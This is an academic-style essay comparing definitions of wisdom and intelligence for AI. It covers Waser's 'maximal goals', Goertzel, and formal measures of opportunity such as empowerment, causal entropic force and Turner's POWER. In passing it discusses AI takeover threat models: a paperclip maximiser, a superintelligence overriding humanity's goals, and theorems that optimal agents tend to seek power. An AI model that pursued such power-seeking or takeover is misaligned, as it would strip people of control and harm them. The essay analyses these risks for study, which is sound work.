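In the comments, a reader imagined a wise being that splits itself into many fragments, each with different goals and no knowledge of its origin. The being lets them breed so that the goals multiply, and occasionally edits out the parts that have gone wrong. The reader called this "theological fiction" and doubted that Waser meant anything like it, but Waser replied that it was pretty close to what he had in mind. On his account, then, a mind can become wiser by adding goals to the world as well as by achieving existing ones.

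A later comment described a machine that creates as many new humans as it can, all with lives far better than anyone has now. It leaves existing people unharmed but gives them no part in this paradise, because it judges them unfit for it. The commenter asked whether this would be a good outcome or a failure. Waser's definition seems to make it a good outcome if the new humans have enough varied goals to outweigh those existing people would have to give up. Many of the people left out would call it a failure, even if they agreed that the machine was wise in Waser's sense.

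### Why the paperclip maker has little wisdom

Waser rates the paperclip maker as intelligent but very low in wisdom because it pursues one specified goal. He thinks it cannot go on to another goal because completing the first means turning itself into paperclips. A reader objected that a genuine paperclip maximiser would try to make its paperclips last forever. In that case it might keep some machinery to guard them, but it would still achieve only one goal.

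The low rating does not follow from the definition as Waser words it. He defines wisdom as an ability, and a machine that can dismantle planets could presumably also cure diseases, build schools and help people with most of their projects, though it has no goal of doing so. If we treat it like the bored child who can solve the puzzle but leaves the page blank, it has the ability to achieve maximal goals and is therefore very wise. To rate it low, Waser has to count only the goals that the machine will actually achieve.

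So wisdom, in his sense, must include inclination as well as ability. This agrees with ordinary usage, since people call someone wise for how she lives and what she advises, not for what she could do if she cared. The contrast between intelligence and wisdom is therefore partly one between skill and motivation, because an intelligent agent can have any goals, but a wise one must by definition want other agents to achieve theirs.

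Waser extends the criticism to machines with a single final goal, which he understood the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) to be proposing. He argues that such a machine would have very little wisdom unless that goal included achieving as many goals as possible. He thinks humans have a single final goal only in unusual situations, such as when they risk their lives to save someone or stimulate their own brains for pleasure.

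### The three goals of morality

*Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* turns the idea into three instructions, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. An agent should not be selfish, and it should not be short-sighted or "over-optimize". It should maximise progress towards all conscious and willed goals, and their fulfilment, giving equal weight to the number of goals and their diversity, and equal weight to its own goals and those of others.

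The words "conscious and willed" exclude a thermostat's setting and a plant's growth towards the light. They also fit badly with the earlier post, in which wisdom helps people achieve goals they don't know they have. The smoker's wish for a long life is not conscious while he overlooks it, so a machine that followed the third instruction literally could ignore that wish.

A reader argued that "selfish" makes sense for humans because they start with self-centred goals, which they balance against other goals such as improving their community. An AI need not have any self-centred goals. The reader asked whether an AI would be selfish if it made its creator happy at the expense of other humans, or made humanity happy at the expense of other animals. The paperclip maker gets nothing for itself and would turn its own body into paperclips, so it is hardly selfish in the everyday sense.

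Readers attacked "over-optimize" even more. One could find no meaning for it except failing to improve things that should be improved. Waser gave the example of people who pursue money at the expense of their happiness. His critic replied that these people's problem is pursuing the wrong thing, not being too good at earning money. An AI that obeyed the instruction would throw away some of its money to avoid having too much, rather than put more effort into making people happy.

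Another reader suggested dropping the warning, because telling an agent with one top-level goal to optimise that goal already tells it not to sacrifice the whole for a part. Waser thanked him and called the point clear and helpful. This was a concession, because the reader's point makes the second instruction redundant for any agent that follows the third.

He had a better argument for the warning, though he gave it little emphasis. He said that people who run simulations often see one run normally and then jump to extreme and unlikely values because the programmers left out a minor detail. Pushing hard towards a goal is dangerous when the people who specified it may have made a mistake. That would be a good reason for caution about the third instruction itself, since nobody has said exactly how to measure the number and diversity of goals.

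Waser also claimed that his goals agree with what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Waser thinks that such people would want to achieve their own goals and would see that a community does best for everyone's goals when its members are ethical. They would also conclude that the community should punish unethical members, if only by refusing to help them. They would therefore choose to be ethical, so that others help them and do not interfere. But this argument rests on self-interest, so it gives an agent no reason to weigh the goals of people who can neither help nor hinder it equally with its own, as the third instruction requires.

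### Goertzel's broader goals

In 2009 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who took intelligence to be about achieving complex goals, described several aspects of wisdom. One is using experience effectively, and another is having a general intelligence rather than one suited to particular sorts of goals. He thought wisdom also involves the choice of goals. A wise mind, in his view, attends to long-term goals more than short-term ones, and to goals that extend beyond itself to other minds and even the cosmos.

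Goertzel and Waser agree that intelligence alone does not make a mind attend to other people's goals. Waser thinks wisdom requires achieving many different goals, whereas Goertzel thinks a single goal can be broad enough if it covers enough minds and enough time. A machine whose only goal was to keep life on Earth flourishing for a billion years could be very wise by Goertzel's definition, but Waser's would require that flourishing to include the achievement of many different goals.

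The paperclip maker is an awkward case for Goertzel because its goal extends across the universe and, if the paperclips are to last, over an enormous span of time. The goal fails to qualify as broad only because a broad goal must also include other minds. The aspect he calls generality overlaps with Legg and Hutter's definition. They already treat success in many environments as part of intelligence, while Goertzel treats it as part of wisdom.

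He also concludes that trying to go beyond the human condition as people now understand it may be the best way to become wiser, which shows how far this kind of wisdom can depart from common sense. Someone who considers accepting human limits a large part of wisdom would say that he has described a different quality.

### Whether goals can be counted

A reader of Waser's first post asked by what measure goals could be "maximal". He wrote that counting goals looked like counting clouds, and that from one point of view there is only one goal, utility.

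Anyone can restate a list of goals as the single goal of achieving everything on it. Waser partly answers this objection in his post by allowing that a machine with one top-level goal could be wise if that goal included achieving as many goals as possible. He is evidently counting the different things a machine would bring about, however its designers word its goal.

Goals are hard to count because the same desire can be described as one goal or as many. A cook making dinner for her friends has one goal if we describe it as a pleasant evening, but twenty if we list the hot soup, the fresh bread, the music and each guest's comfort. Her neighbour, who wants to sleep, has one. A machine that maximised the number of goals achieved might treat the two equally or favour the cook by twenty to one, depending on the description, even though neither person's desires have changed.

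Waser replied that he was fully aware of the difficulty, including the problem of endless identical copies, and that "maximal" means the largest in number and the most diverse "in equal measure". Requiring diversity helps with the copies, because a machine could not gain much wisdom by creating a million people who all want the same cup of tea. It does little for the case of the cook's neighbour, because wanting soup and wanting music are different goals.

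"In equal measure" is also ambiguous. Suppose one plan fulfils ten goals of two kinds, while another fulfils six goals of five kinds. If we add the two numbers, the first plan scores higher, 12 to 11. If we multiply them, the second scores higher, 30 to 20. Both methods treat number and diversity alike, so both fit Waser's phrase. Either method also requires someone to decide when two goals belong to the same kind. Waser correctly identifies what a simple count leaves out, but he doesn't provide a measure.

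Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, proposed a more workable approach based on instrumental goals that help with almost any other goal: self-improvement, rationality and integrity, preventing fraud, survival, efficiency in acquiring and using resources, community, and reproduction. By then he was writing about morality, which he defined, following the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, as suppressing or regulating selfishness and making cooperative social life possible. One could then score an action by how it affects other individuals' fulfilment of the instrumental goals.

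This list of means that serve many goals mostly avoids the need to count people's possible goals. For example, we can tell without counting that a burglar who empties a neighbour's bank account has made many of the neighbour's possible goals harder to achieve. The list therefore comes closer to measuring opportunities than "maximal goals" did. It still needs weights, because an action can make people safer but less efficient, and Waser left the measurement of diversity and justice for future work. Other researchers have avoided such lists by measuring options directly.

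### Whether many goals make an agent far-sighted

Waser's second nightmare, after the paperclip maker, is a superintelligence that "shortsightedly" puts one of its personal goals above all the goals of humanity. He compares this to giving up a positive-sum game, in which everyone can gain and which might have gone on forever, for a modest short-term profit. He says a wise mind would not do this, because achieving the most goals requires looking to the longest term.

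A reader saw nothing short-sighted in such a takeover. A superintelligence that doesn't care about human goals loses nothing it values when those goals fail. If it can get what it wants without compromise, it is being effective. Waser complained that the reader had used a paperclip maximiser to attack a remark about minds with several personal goals. His remark was indeed about such minds, but the objection works just as well if none of those goals concerns anyone else.

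He then made the stronger claim that an agent with a single goal "does not care about the long-term at all", and that agents care more about the long term as they acquire more goals. Another reader gave the counterexample of a machine that wants one paperclip to last as long as possible and uses every available resource to protect it. This machine would have only one goal but think further ahead than any human. An agent can also have many goals that are all short-term, like a child with thirty wishes for the last afternoon of a holiday.

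Waser's claim is partly true. A landowner who wants timber, shade, birdsong and somewhere to walk has more reasons to leave a wood standing than one who wants only timber. But the second landowner will not clear the wood either if he wants timber every year for a century. When an agent wants things matters separately from how many things it wants, and the counterexample shows that the general claim is false.

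It is also doubtful that far-sightedness is safe. One reader of the three goals said that AIs are unlikely to share humans' trouble with thinking ahead, and that some of the ways an AI might destroy humanity come from taking too long a view.

### Whether intelligence already includes the long view

Waser wrote that wisdom requires looking at the longest term and not focusing on a small number of goals. A reader answered that, for an AI, he would just call this intelligence. Waser replied that if intelligence required having many goals, a paperclip maximiser would not be intelligent, although by most definitions it is. He saw no use in removing the distinction between wisdom and intelligence, since it might help people avoid the most dangerous kind of machine.

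That reply works for the number of goals, because an agent can be extremely capable and want only one thing, and it is useful to have separate words for capability and range of concerns. It works poorly for time, because the reader went on to say that an agent which sacrifices its long-term goals to short-term ones doesn't seem very intelligent, and Legg and Hutter's formula supports this. In their playground slide example, the agent that climbs now in order to slide later gets the higher score. Intelligence already includes foresight in pursuit of one's own goals, so only concern for more goals is left to distinguish wisdom.

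*Tentatively against making AIs wise*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection to a different definition of wisdom, as thinking that avoids large-scale errors. The post argues that this is too close to good thinking in general, since avoiding large errors is surely a key part of reasoning well. It suggests that the distinguishing feature of wisdom is intuition, and compares wisdom to the component of a game-playing program that quickly identifies which moves look promising. Being smart is closer to what another component does, which is to work slowly through the possible sequences of moves.

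On that view, wisdom is a way of thinking that is compatible with any goals, so a paperclip maker with superb intuition would be wise. Much of the psychology of wisdom also concerns how people think, including their sensitivity to context, intellectual humility and ability to combine different perspectives. Waser's definition includes none of these. It is closer to balance theory, a psychological account in which wise people use their knowledge for the common good and balance their own interests against those of others and the short term against the long term.

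### Whether "wisdom" is another name for safe AI

The reader who tried out Waser's definitions with nonsense words suspected that "wisdom" was only a label for safe AI, but Waser was right to deny it. Deep Blue has one specified goal and is harmless. The machine that builds a paradise for a new race of humans has many goals, and existing people might reasonably fear it. So it is an open question whether having as many and as varied goals as possible makes a machine safe.

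Waser argues that minds with specified or personal goals are dangerous because you will be very unhappy if their goals conflict with yours, whereas a mind with maximal goals "tries to achieve all goals, including yours". But people's goals conflict with one another. If your house stands in the way of a railway that would serve 10,000 travellers, a machine that gives all goals equal weight may consider your wish to keep the house and still demolish it. You are safer with this machine than with one that ignores you, but how safe depends on what everyone else wants and how the machine weighs their goals against yours.

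The same reader complained that Waser had said nothing about how to build such a mind. Waser later responded by proposing emotions that a machine could not modify and that could overrule its calculations, much as guilt and shame restrain people who could gain by cheating. He still believed that sociability would eventually be the stronger drive in advanced minds. But he accepted that a less developed intelligence with badly designed motives could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and he wanted the emotions in place from the start.

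## How opportunities for goals can be measured

Waser never worked out how to count goals. Economists who study freedom of choice and researchers who want robots to explore before anyone gives them a task have faced a similar problem. They have produced several exact measures of what an agent could do from its current state, including empowerment, causal entropic force, POWER and a simple count of options.

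A small example is enough to compare ways of measuring opportunities. A traveller comes to a fork in the road. One path leads only to outcome a. The other leads to a workshop, where she can make any one of b, c, d and e, but not a. Whichever outcome she gets is permanent.

If she wants a, the path is certain to give it to her and the workshop is certain not to, so the path scores 1 and the workshop scores 0. If she has to choose before she knows what she will want, and is equally likely to want any of the five outcomes, the path scores 1/5 and the workshop scores 4/5. In general, if p is the probability that she will want a, the path scores p and the workshop scores 1 − p, so the workshop is better whenever p is below one half. Adding forty more outcomes to the workshop would change the scores only if there was some chance that she would want one of them.

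### Counting options

A simple count gives a score of 1 for the path and 4 for the workshop. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) examines how to rank opportunity sets, the sets of alternatives from which a person can choose, by how much freedom of choice they offer. It proves that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must rank the sets by their number of alternatives.

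The philosopher van Hees (2004) sets out the axioms in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. *Indifference between no-choice situations* means that all single-option sets are equal, because none of them offers any choice. *Strict monotonicity* means that a pair of options is better than either option alone. *Independence* means that adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare.

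The traveller's outcomes show how these axioms lead to counting. By indifference, {a} and {b} offer equal freedom. Adding c to both keeps them equal, so {a, c} equals {b, c}. Similarly, {c} equals {d}, and adding b to both makes {b, c} equal to {b, d}. So {a, c} equals {b, d}, although they have no member in common. Swapping one member at a time like this shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. For sets of different sizes, {b, c} offers more freedom than {c} by monotonicity. Adding d to both shows that a set of three offers more freedom than a set of two, and then adding e shows the same for four and three. The workshop therefore offers more freedom than the path, whatever a is.

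Pattanaik and Xu called counting options a "naive principle". According to van Hees, they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, since axioms that lead to such a naive rule cannot all be right, and they suspected the independence axiom was at fault. In their example, a person who can travel only by train has as much freedom as one who can travel only in a blue car. If both are also offered a red car, independence implies that they still have equal freedom. But the choice between a train and a red car is surely wider than the choice between a blue car and a red one.

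Economists have tried to improve on counting options by also measuring how different the options are. One proposal uses the greatest distance between any two options in the set. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, people who may express only the two extremes of the left-right political scale have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. But under this method, a choice between a blue train and a red bus offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine, as long as the two options in each pair count as dissimilar.

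Van Hees tried weakening independence, so that the effect of a new option depends on its distance from the nearest option already in the set. If two sets offer equal freedom, a new option adds more to the set it is further from. If one set offers more freedom, it still does after the new option is added to both, provided that the option is at least as far from it as from the other set. He shows that these conditions can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a travel agent sells holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, and a customer offered only the one-week holiday has as much freedom as a customer offered only the four-week holiday. If both are then offered the three-week holiday, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one than from four. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option in each set, so after it is added, {1, 2, 3} still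 offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added before the three-week one, {2, 3, 4} offers more freedom than {1, 2, 3}. Using the distance to the furthest option causes similar problems. The obvious measures of diversity therefore fail, though Van Hees doesn't claim that every measure does.

### Empowerment

Counting also assumes that the traveller gets exactly what she chooses. Empowerment drops this assumption. The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its own future. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the version for a single step:

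𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is its action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, how much one learns on average about A by seeing S′. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible actions.

Suppose a friend sees only what the traveller brings home and has to guess what she did. In the workshop, if the traveller is equally likely to make b, c, d or e, seeing the result narrows four possibilities to one, which gives as much information as two yes-or-no answers, or 2 bits. No other distribution over her choices gives the friend more information, so the workshop's empowerment is 2 bits. On the path, everything she does leads to a, so the friend learns nothing and the empowerment is 0. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent without control has 0 bits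 of empowerment, and an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits.

Unreliable tools reduce empowerment. If each attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time and produces each of the other three outcomes 10 per cent of the time, the workshop's empowerment falls to about 0.64 bits. If the result is completely random whatever she does, empowerment is 0, even though four outcomes are possible.

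The probabilities in the formula are used only to measure the situation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the distribution that achieves the maximum differs from the one that governs how an empowerment-driven agent acts. For example, a traveller who has made b every day for thirty years still has 2 bits of empowerment.

The measure counts only influence that the agent can observe. If the traveller can't tell d from e, she has three distinguishable outcomes, or about 1.58 bits. The measure also depends on the number of steps considered. At the fork, she has 1 bit over one step because she can go to the path or the workshop. Over two steps she can reach all five outcomes, so she has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

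Researchers use empowerment as a motive for agents that have no other goal. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects empowerment to the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness. Seligman's idea is that people learn to avoid situations in which their actions seem to have random results or none, and that being forced into them can harm people's mental health. The paper also cites experiments in which people found a control task frustrating when their empowerment was low and did better when it was high. That is some evidence that people care about having control, though a person may want control without being intelligent.

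### Causal entropic force

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) connects intelligence much more directly to keeping many possible futures open. It starts from the physics of entropic forces. A stretched rubber band, for example, pulls back largely because its molecules can be crumpled in many more ways than they can be straight. Physicists write such a force as F = T∇S, where T is the temperature, S is the entropy (roughly the logarithm of the number of available arrangements), and ∇S points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest.

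Wissner-Gross and Freer apply entropy to whole paths into the future instead of arrangements at one moment. Their causal path entropy measures how varied a system's possible paths are, from its present state up to a time horizon τ. They define a force that pushes the system towards states from which more varied futures are open. A second free parameter, the causal path temperature, sets the force's strength. The force vanishes if the horizon shrinks to zero, if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere.

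They applied this force to simulated objects in four experiments:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point furthest from the walls.
- A cart swung up a pole that was hanging from it and kept the pole upright. From there the pole can easily swing to any other angle.
- A large disc, standing for an animal, hit a smaller disc into a narrow tube, which knocked out a third disc that the large one could not have reached.
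- Two discs in separate compartments lined up and pulled together on the two ends of a string, which brought an object within reach of both.

The last two experiments imitate tests of tool use and cooperation in animals such as chimpanzees, crows and elephants. Wissner-Gross and Freer believed they were the first to show "only a simple physical process" succeeding on such tests, and suggested that they had found a potentially universal model of adaptive behaviour. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* summarises the larger conjecture that intelligent behaviour emerges from an agent's effort to ensure its future freedom of action.

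In the New Yorker article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) call the physics behind Wissner-Gross and Freer's force "make-believe". They are right that a real gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box, and that no law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole. These facts count against calling the force a law of physics, but not against using it to build agents. Wissner-Gross and Freer added the force to their simulated objects, and they suggest that an agent could estimate it by simulating its own possible futures.

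Marcus and Davis's complaint about handpicked cases is stronger. In the tool experiment, the designers arranged the scene so that the large disc would have the most options once it touched the disc in the tube, which stood for food. The same force would have made it fetch a pebble. An ape with a stick wants to eat, and Marcus and Davis note that one can explain this as keeping options open only by adding that a well-fed ape can do more things. They think the theory needs a different account of what counts as an option in every situation.

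In *Comment*, the neurophysicist Kappen (2013) questions whether the formula produces the reported behaviour. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If random noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount, so the total is the same for every starting point. Entropy then rises in no direction, and the force is zero. Kappen argues that the walls of the box do not change this, because the elastic collisions that Wissner-Gross and Freer used only mirror the paths and leave their entropy unchanged.

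Kappen's argument applies when time advances in steps, however small. In continuous time, the path entropy becomes infinite. Entropy relative to a reference process could replace it and might produce a force, but the paper doesn't specify a reference process. Kappen allows that his objection may not apply to the tool and cooperation results if parts of those systems are hidden, but he says it does apply to the box and the pole. If he is right, the two simplest demonstrations worked for a reason that the published formula doesn't explain.

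Having many possible futures is also different from being able to choose among them. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups, describes it as an argument from maximum ignorance, in which all available future paths are equally probable. But a dinghy adrift in a storm may have far more possible paths than one at anchor, even though its crew control none of them. If the traveller chooses at random in a workshop where the tools work properly, the entropy of the outcome is 2 bits. The entropy is the same if the tools themselves work at random, but her empowerment is then 0.

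### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues measure a state by how useful it would be for a range of possible goals. They represent each goal as a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the greatest expected discounted reward that an agent could collect from state s onwards if its goal were R, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over many reward functions, drawn from a distribution that somebody has to choose. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step, so an agent that could get 1 at every later step, whatever its goal, has a POWER of 1.

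Suppose that each outcome's value to the traveller is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and that she receives this value at every step after reaching the outcome. The discount factor then cancels out, and POWER is the average value of the best outcome she can reach. On the path she can reach only a, so POWER is 1/2. In the workshop she can choose the best of four outcomes. The probability that all four values are less than x is x⁴, so the average value of the best is the area under 1 − x⁴ between 0 and 1, which is 4/5. With n outcomes, POWER is n/(n + 1).

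POWER also falls when the tools are unreliable. If the tools succeed 70 per cent of the time, as before, the workshop's POWER is 0.68. If they work at random, it is 1/2, the same as the path's.

Turner and colleagues also prove theorems about when agents with many different goals would do best by seeking POWER, but the measure doesn't depend on those theorems.

Economists already had a similar way to compare sets of options. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) describes Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If her preferences are fixed and known, the usual economic approach values her options by the best one alone, so losing every other career doesn't reduce that value. But if she might turn out to prefer teaching, having both careers open is worth something to her. An "effective freedom" ranking puts one set of options above another only if its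 best option is at least as good under every preference she might have. By that standard, nobody can rank the path against the workshop if either a or b could turn out to be what the traveller wants most.

Kenneth Arrow extended this ranking by assigning probabilities to the possible preferences and averaging the value of the best option, much as POWER does. Foster notes that Arrow's measure can reduce to counting options if all preference orderings are equally likely. In the traveller's example with independent values, POWER is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three, 4/5 for four and so on. It likewise ranks sets in the same order as counting their options, though each new option adds less than the last.

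### Options that differ by a grain of dust

If b, c, d and e are chairs that differ only in the position of a grain of dust, the workshop offers hardly more choice than the path, but most of the measures don't change.

| Measure | Path | Workshop | Workshop with random results | Workshop with near-identical chairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of options | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
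| Path entropy, if she acts at random | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER, all values independent | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| POWER, chairs always equally valuable | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The count for the random workshop is 1 because everything the traveller can do there leads to the same lottery. The score of 4/5 in the last column is based on the assumption that she might love chair b and loathe chair c. If nearly identical chairs always have the same value, the best of the four is worth no more than any one of them, so the workshop scores 1/2 instead.

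Trivial options can also outweigh important ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, remark that people care whether a room is clean, not about the position of each dust particle. They compare two arrangements in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. In the first, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step, but none of the switches affects her goals. That gives her eight possibilities at each step, or 9 bits over three steps. In the second, the switches don't work, but she can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore much higher in the first arrangement, even though she can't achieve any of her goals there.

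This case could seem designed to make empowerment look bad, but they also ran simulations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no option was worthless. They ranked 50 states in each of 1,000 random environments by empowerment and by a score that rises with the chances of attaining the goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Empowerment is thus a rough guide to how many goals a person could achieve when any outcome might be a goal, but it can be a very poor guide when most outcomes matter to nobody.

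A researcher can leave dust out of the measurement. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, and only those parts count. A sensor that registers chairs but not dust reduces the last workshop to 0 bits, but someone has to choose that sensor.

Another solution starts from a list of goals instead of outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a measure by Heitzig and Potham that takes the probability of attaining each goal, raises it to a power and adds up the results. The published score is the logarithm of this sum. With a power of 1, two goals that each have an even chance add as much to the sum as one certain goal. With a power of 2, they add half as much, so reliability is worth more than breadth. If the list includes "have a chair" but no goals about dust, the four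 chairs add one opportunity instead of four.

### Promises and burnt bridges

People often benefit from giving up options. Marcus and Davis observe that apes, which prefer grapes to cucumbers, grab the grapes rather than wait forever to keep both options open. They add that people deliberately restrict their options when they marry, and that this doesn't make them irrational.

The grapes example is a problem for any theory that defines intelligence only as keeping options open. Once the traveller has made b, she has nothing left to choose, so her empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. If she maximised only empowerment and could wait in the workshop indefinitely, she would never pick up a tool, even though most opportunities are useful because people eventually take one and lose the others.

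Opportunity measures can accommodate promises more easily. A carpenter who promises a table by Friday can no longer spend the week fishing. But keeping promises gets him deposits, credit and better commissions, so he may have more options over the year than a carpenter who never makes promises. Whether the promise counts as a loss or a gain depends on the period over which options are measured, and defenders of opportunity measures can reply that critics have chosen too short a period.

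This reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose a general burns the only bridge behind his army. The enemy sees that he cannot retreat, decides that a battle isn't worth the losses, and leaves him the town. With the bridge still standing, he could have brought about four different outcomes, all of them after a battle. Burning it reduces the count of possible outcomes from 4 to 1, empowerment from 2 bits to 0, and POWER with independent values from 4/5 to 1/2. If he wanted the town intact, burning the bridge was still his cleverest option.

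The general gains only because other people respond to what he can no longer do. If nothing else changes, removing an option cannot raise the best value an agent can achieve for any goal, so it cannot raise POWER. It cannot raise empowerment either, because an agent can always leave an extra action unused.

Both measures also assume that the agent makes the best possible use of its options, which people often don't do. For example, an evening without cigarettes might be worth 0.9 to a smoker, and an evening with them 0.2. If he gives in to temptation 60 per cent of the time, his evenings are worth 0.48 on average. If he throws the packet away, they are worth 0.9. His best attainable evening is worth 0.9 in both cases, so a measure based only on the best attainable value doesn't capture the benefit of removing the option to smoke.

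### Which goals matter

Anyone who measures options has to take some view of which goals matter, even if they never mention goals. Foster says that counting options suffers from "profound arbitrariness", since it uses no information about what anyone wants. Someone counting options must decide whether a red car and a blue car are one option or two, and this is partly a judgement about whether people care about colour. Empowerment and causal path entropy both depend on how far ahead one looks. Empowerment also depends on the choice of sensor, and causal path entropy depends on which features of the world distinguish one path from another.

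The dependence is clearest for POWER, because its definition includes a distribution over goals. At the fork, changing that distribution alone can reverse the ranking of the path and the workshop. Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, found a similar dependence in economists' measures. Depending on which preferences one includes, his approach can rank sets of options as if unchosen options had no value, or as if every option had the same intrinsic value.

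A measure of opportunities has to give more weight to the goals that people actually have or might come to have if it is to avoid a result that hardly anyone would accept. Equal weights for all possible goals may seem fairest, but there are vastly more ways to arrange dust than there are diseases to cure. With equal weights, a machine that could arrange dust in any pattern might have more opportunities than one that could cure every disease.

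Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar weakness, because its ranking of agents depends on the choice of reference machine. POWER's distribution is easier to discuss, since people can argue about whether health should count for more than dust in a way they can't about the length of a computer program. But if the distribution were drawn from human interests, POWER would measure the opportunities that humans care about, and it might be a poor guide to the opportunities of an agent with very different goals.

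### Measuring a situation and measuring an agent

A chess grandmaster and a beginner in the same position have the same legal moves. They also have the same empowerment and POWER, because both formulas assume the best possible use of the moves available. If the grandmaster goes to prison, her scores fall but her intelligence doesn't. Counting, empowerment and POWER therefore describe a situation, and none of them, as it stands, is a definition of intelligence.

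Causal entropic force is different because it prescribes how a system moves, so intelligence could be defined as how closely an agent moves that way. This would be a poor definition because it would favour an agent that sailed into a storm for the sake of more varied futures, and it would give an agent no reason to eat the grapes.

POWER can be turned into a measure of an agent in at least two ways. The appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper defines a version for agents that don't choose optimally, which replaces the best possible behaviour with the agent's own way of pursuing each goal. A novice who picks blindly in the workshop then averages 1/2, while an expert who always picks the best outcome averages 4/5, and the difference is entirely due to skill. If we also average over many environments, the result is close to Legg and Hutter's measure, with the advantage that it is based on what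 the agent would do for each goal if it had that goal, so the bored child who leaves the puzzle blank would get credit for being able to solve it. But this version still defines intelligence as achieving goals.

Under an opportunity account, we could measure intelligence by putting several agents in the same starting situations and comparing how much each raises POWER. Suppose two agents start in an empty field where only a is possible. One leaves the field as it is, while the other builds a workshop that offers b, c, d and e in place of a. The builder has raised POWER from 1/2 to 4/5, a gain of 0.3. An agent that inherits an identical workshop rightly gets no credit, since it has done nothing. This measure also distinguishes the two agents that score equally on Legg and Hutter's measure, one with a full storeroom and the other with an empty one, because the stored tools and food would serve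 many goals.

Empowerment could replace POWER when nobody can say which goals are likely, as with a robot exploring an unfamiliar building, provided that the robot's sensor doesn't register irrelevant details such as dust. A plain count of reachable states is too easy to inflate, and path entropy includes futures that the agent doesn't control.

Even the gain in POWER can't be the whole of intelligence. A traveller who knows that she wants a and takes the path gains less POWER than one who also wants a but goes to the workshop and never makes anything. Most people would say the first traveller chose well and the second was foolish. A workable opportunity account has to give some credit for using opportunities as well as for creating them, and this requires information about what the agent wants.

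## Accounts on which an intelligent agent forms or judges its goals

Legg and Hutter's formula defines an agent's goals by a reward signal, and POWER uses a distribution over goals that a researcher chooses. Other writers think that intelligence includes forming goals, or that pursuing some goals shows a lack of intelligence.

### Open-ended intelligence

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute, think most definitions of intelligence leave out its earliest stage. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), they write that general intelligence "never starts with solving a problem but much earlier", while the problem is still taking shape. Legg and Hutter's definition assumes that four things are already in place: a boundary between the agent and its environment, an environment that exists independently of the agent, a clear goal, and some capacity to learn and compute. Real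 agents don't appear ready-made, and Weinbaum and Veitas think the processes that produce them may be intelligent too.

Weinbaum and Veitas call it absurd to avoid depending on particular goals by giving the agent a universal goal that includes them all, because whatever the agent did for some of those goals would damage others. For example, an agent that wanted both to drain a marsh and to keep it wet could not advance one goal without setting back the other. An agent has to favour some goals before it can act intelligently, and they argue that it can come to favour them gradually, through a process that itself takes intelligence. Waser's maximal goals avoid this problem only because he counts goals, so a plan can rank highest by serving more of them than it harms.

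They also object that the standard framework lets the agent learn but treats the environment as unchanging. This suits a maze better than a meeting between two agents who don't know each other's goals and whose goals develop as they talk. Legg and Hutter's framework partly answers this objection, because its environment is a rule that can depend on everything the agent has done, so it can describe a neighbour who changes her mind during a conversation. But the rule also fixes in advance what earns the agent a reward, so the conversation cannot give the agent a new standard of success.

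Weinbaum and Veitas base their alternative on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's concept of individuation, the process by which something becomes a distinct individual with its own boundary and characteristics. For Simondon, this process never quite finishes, because an individual is only a temporarily stable phase and still contains tensions that may change it.

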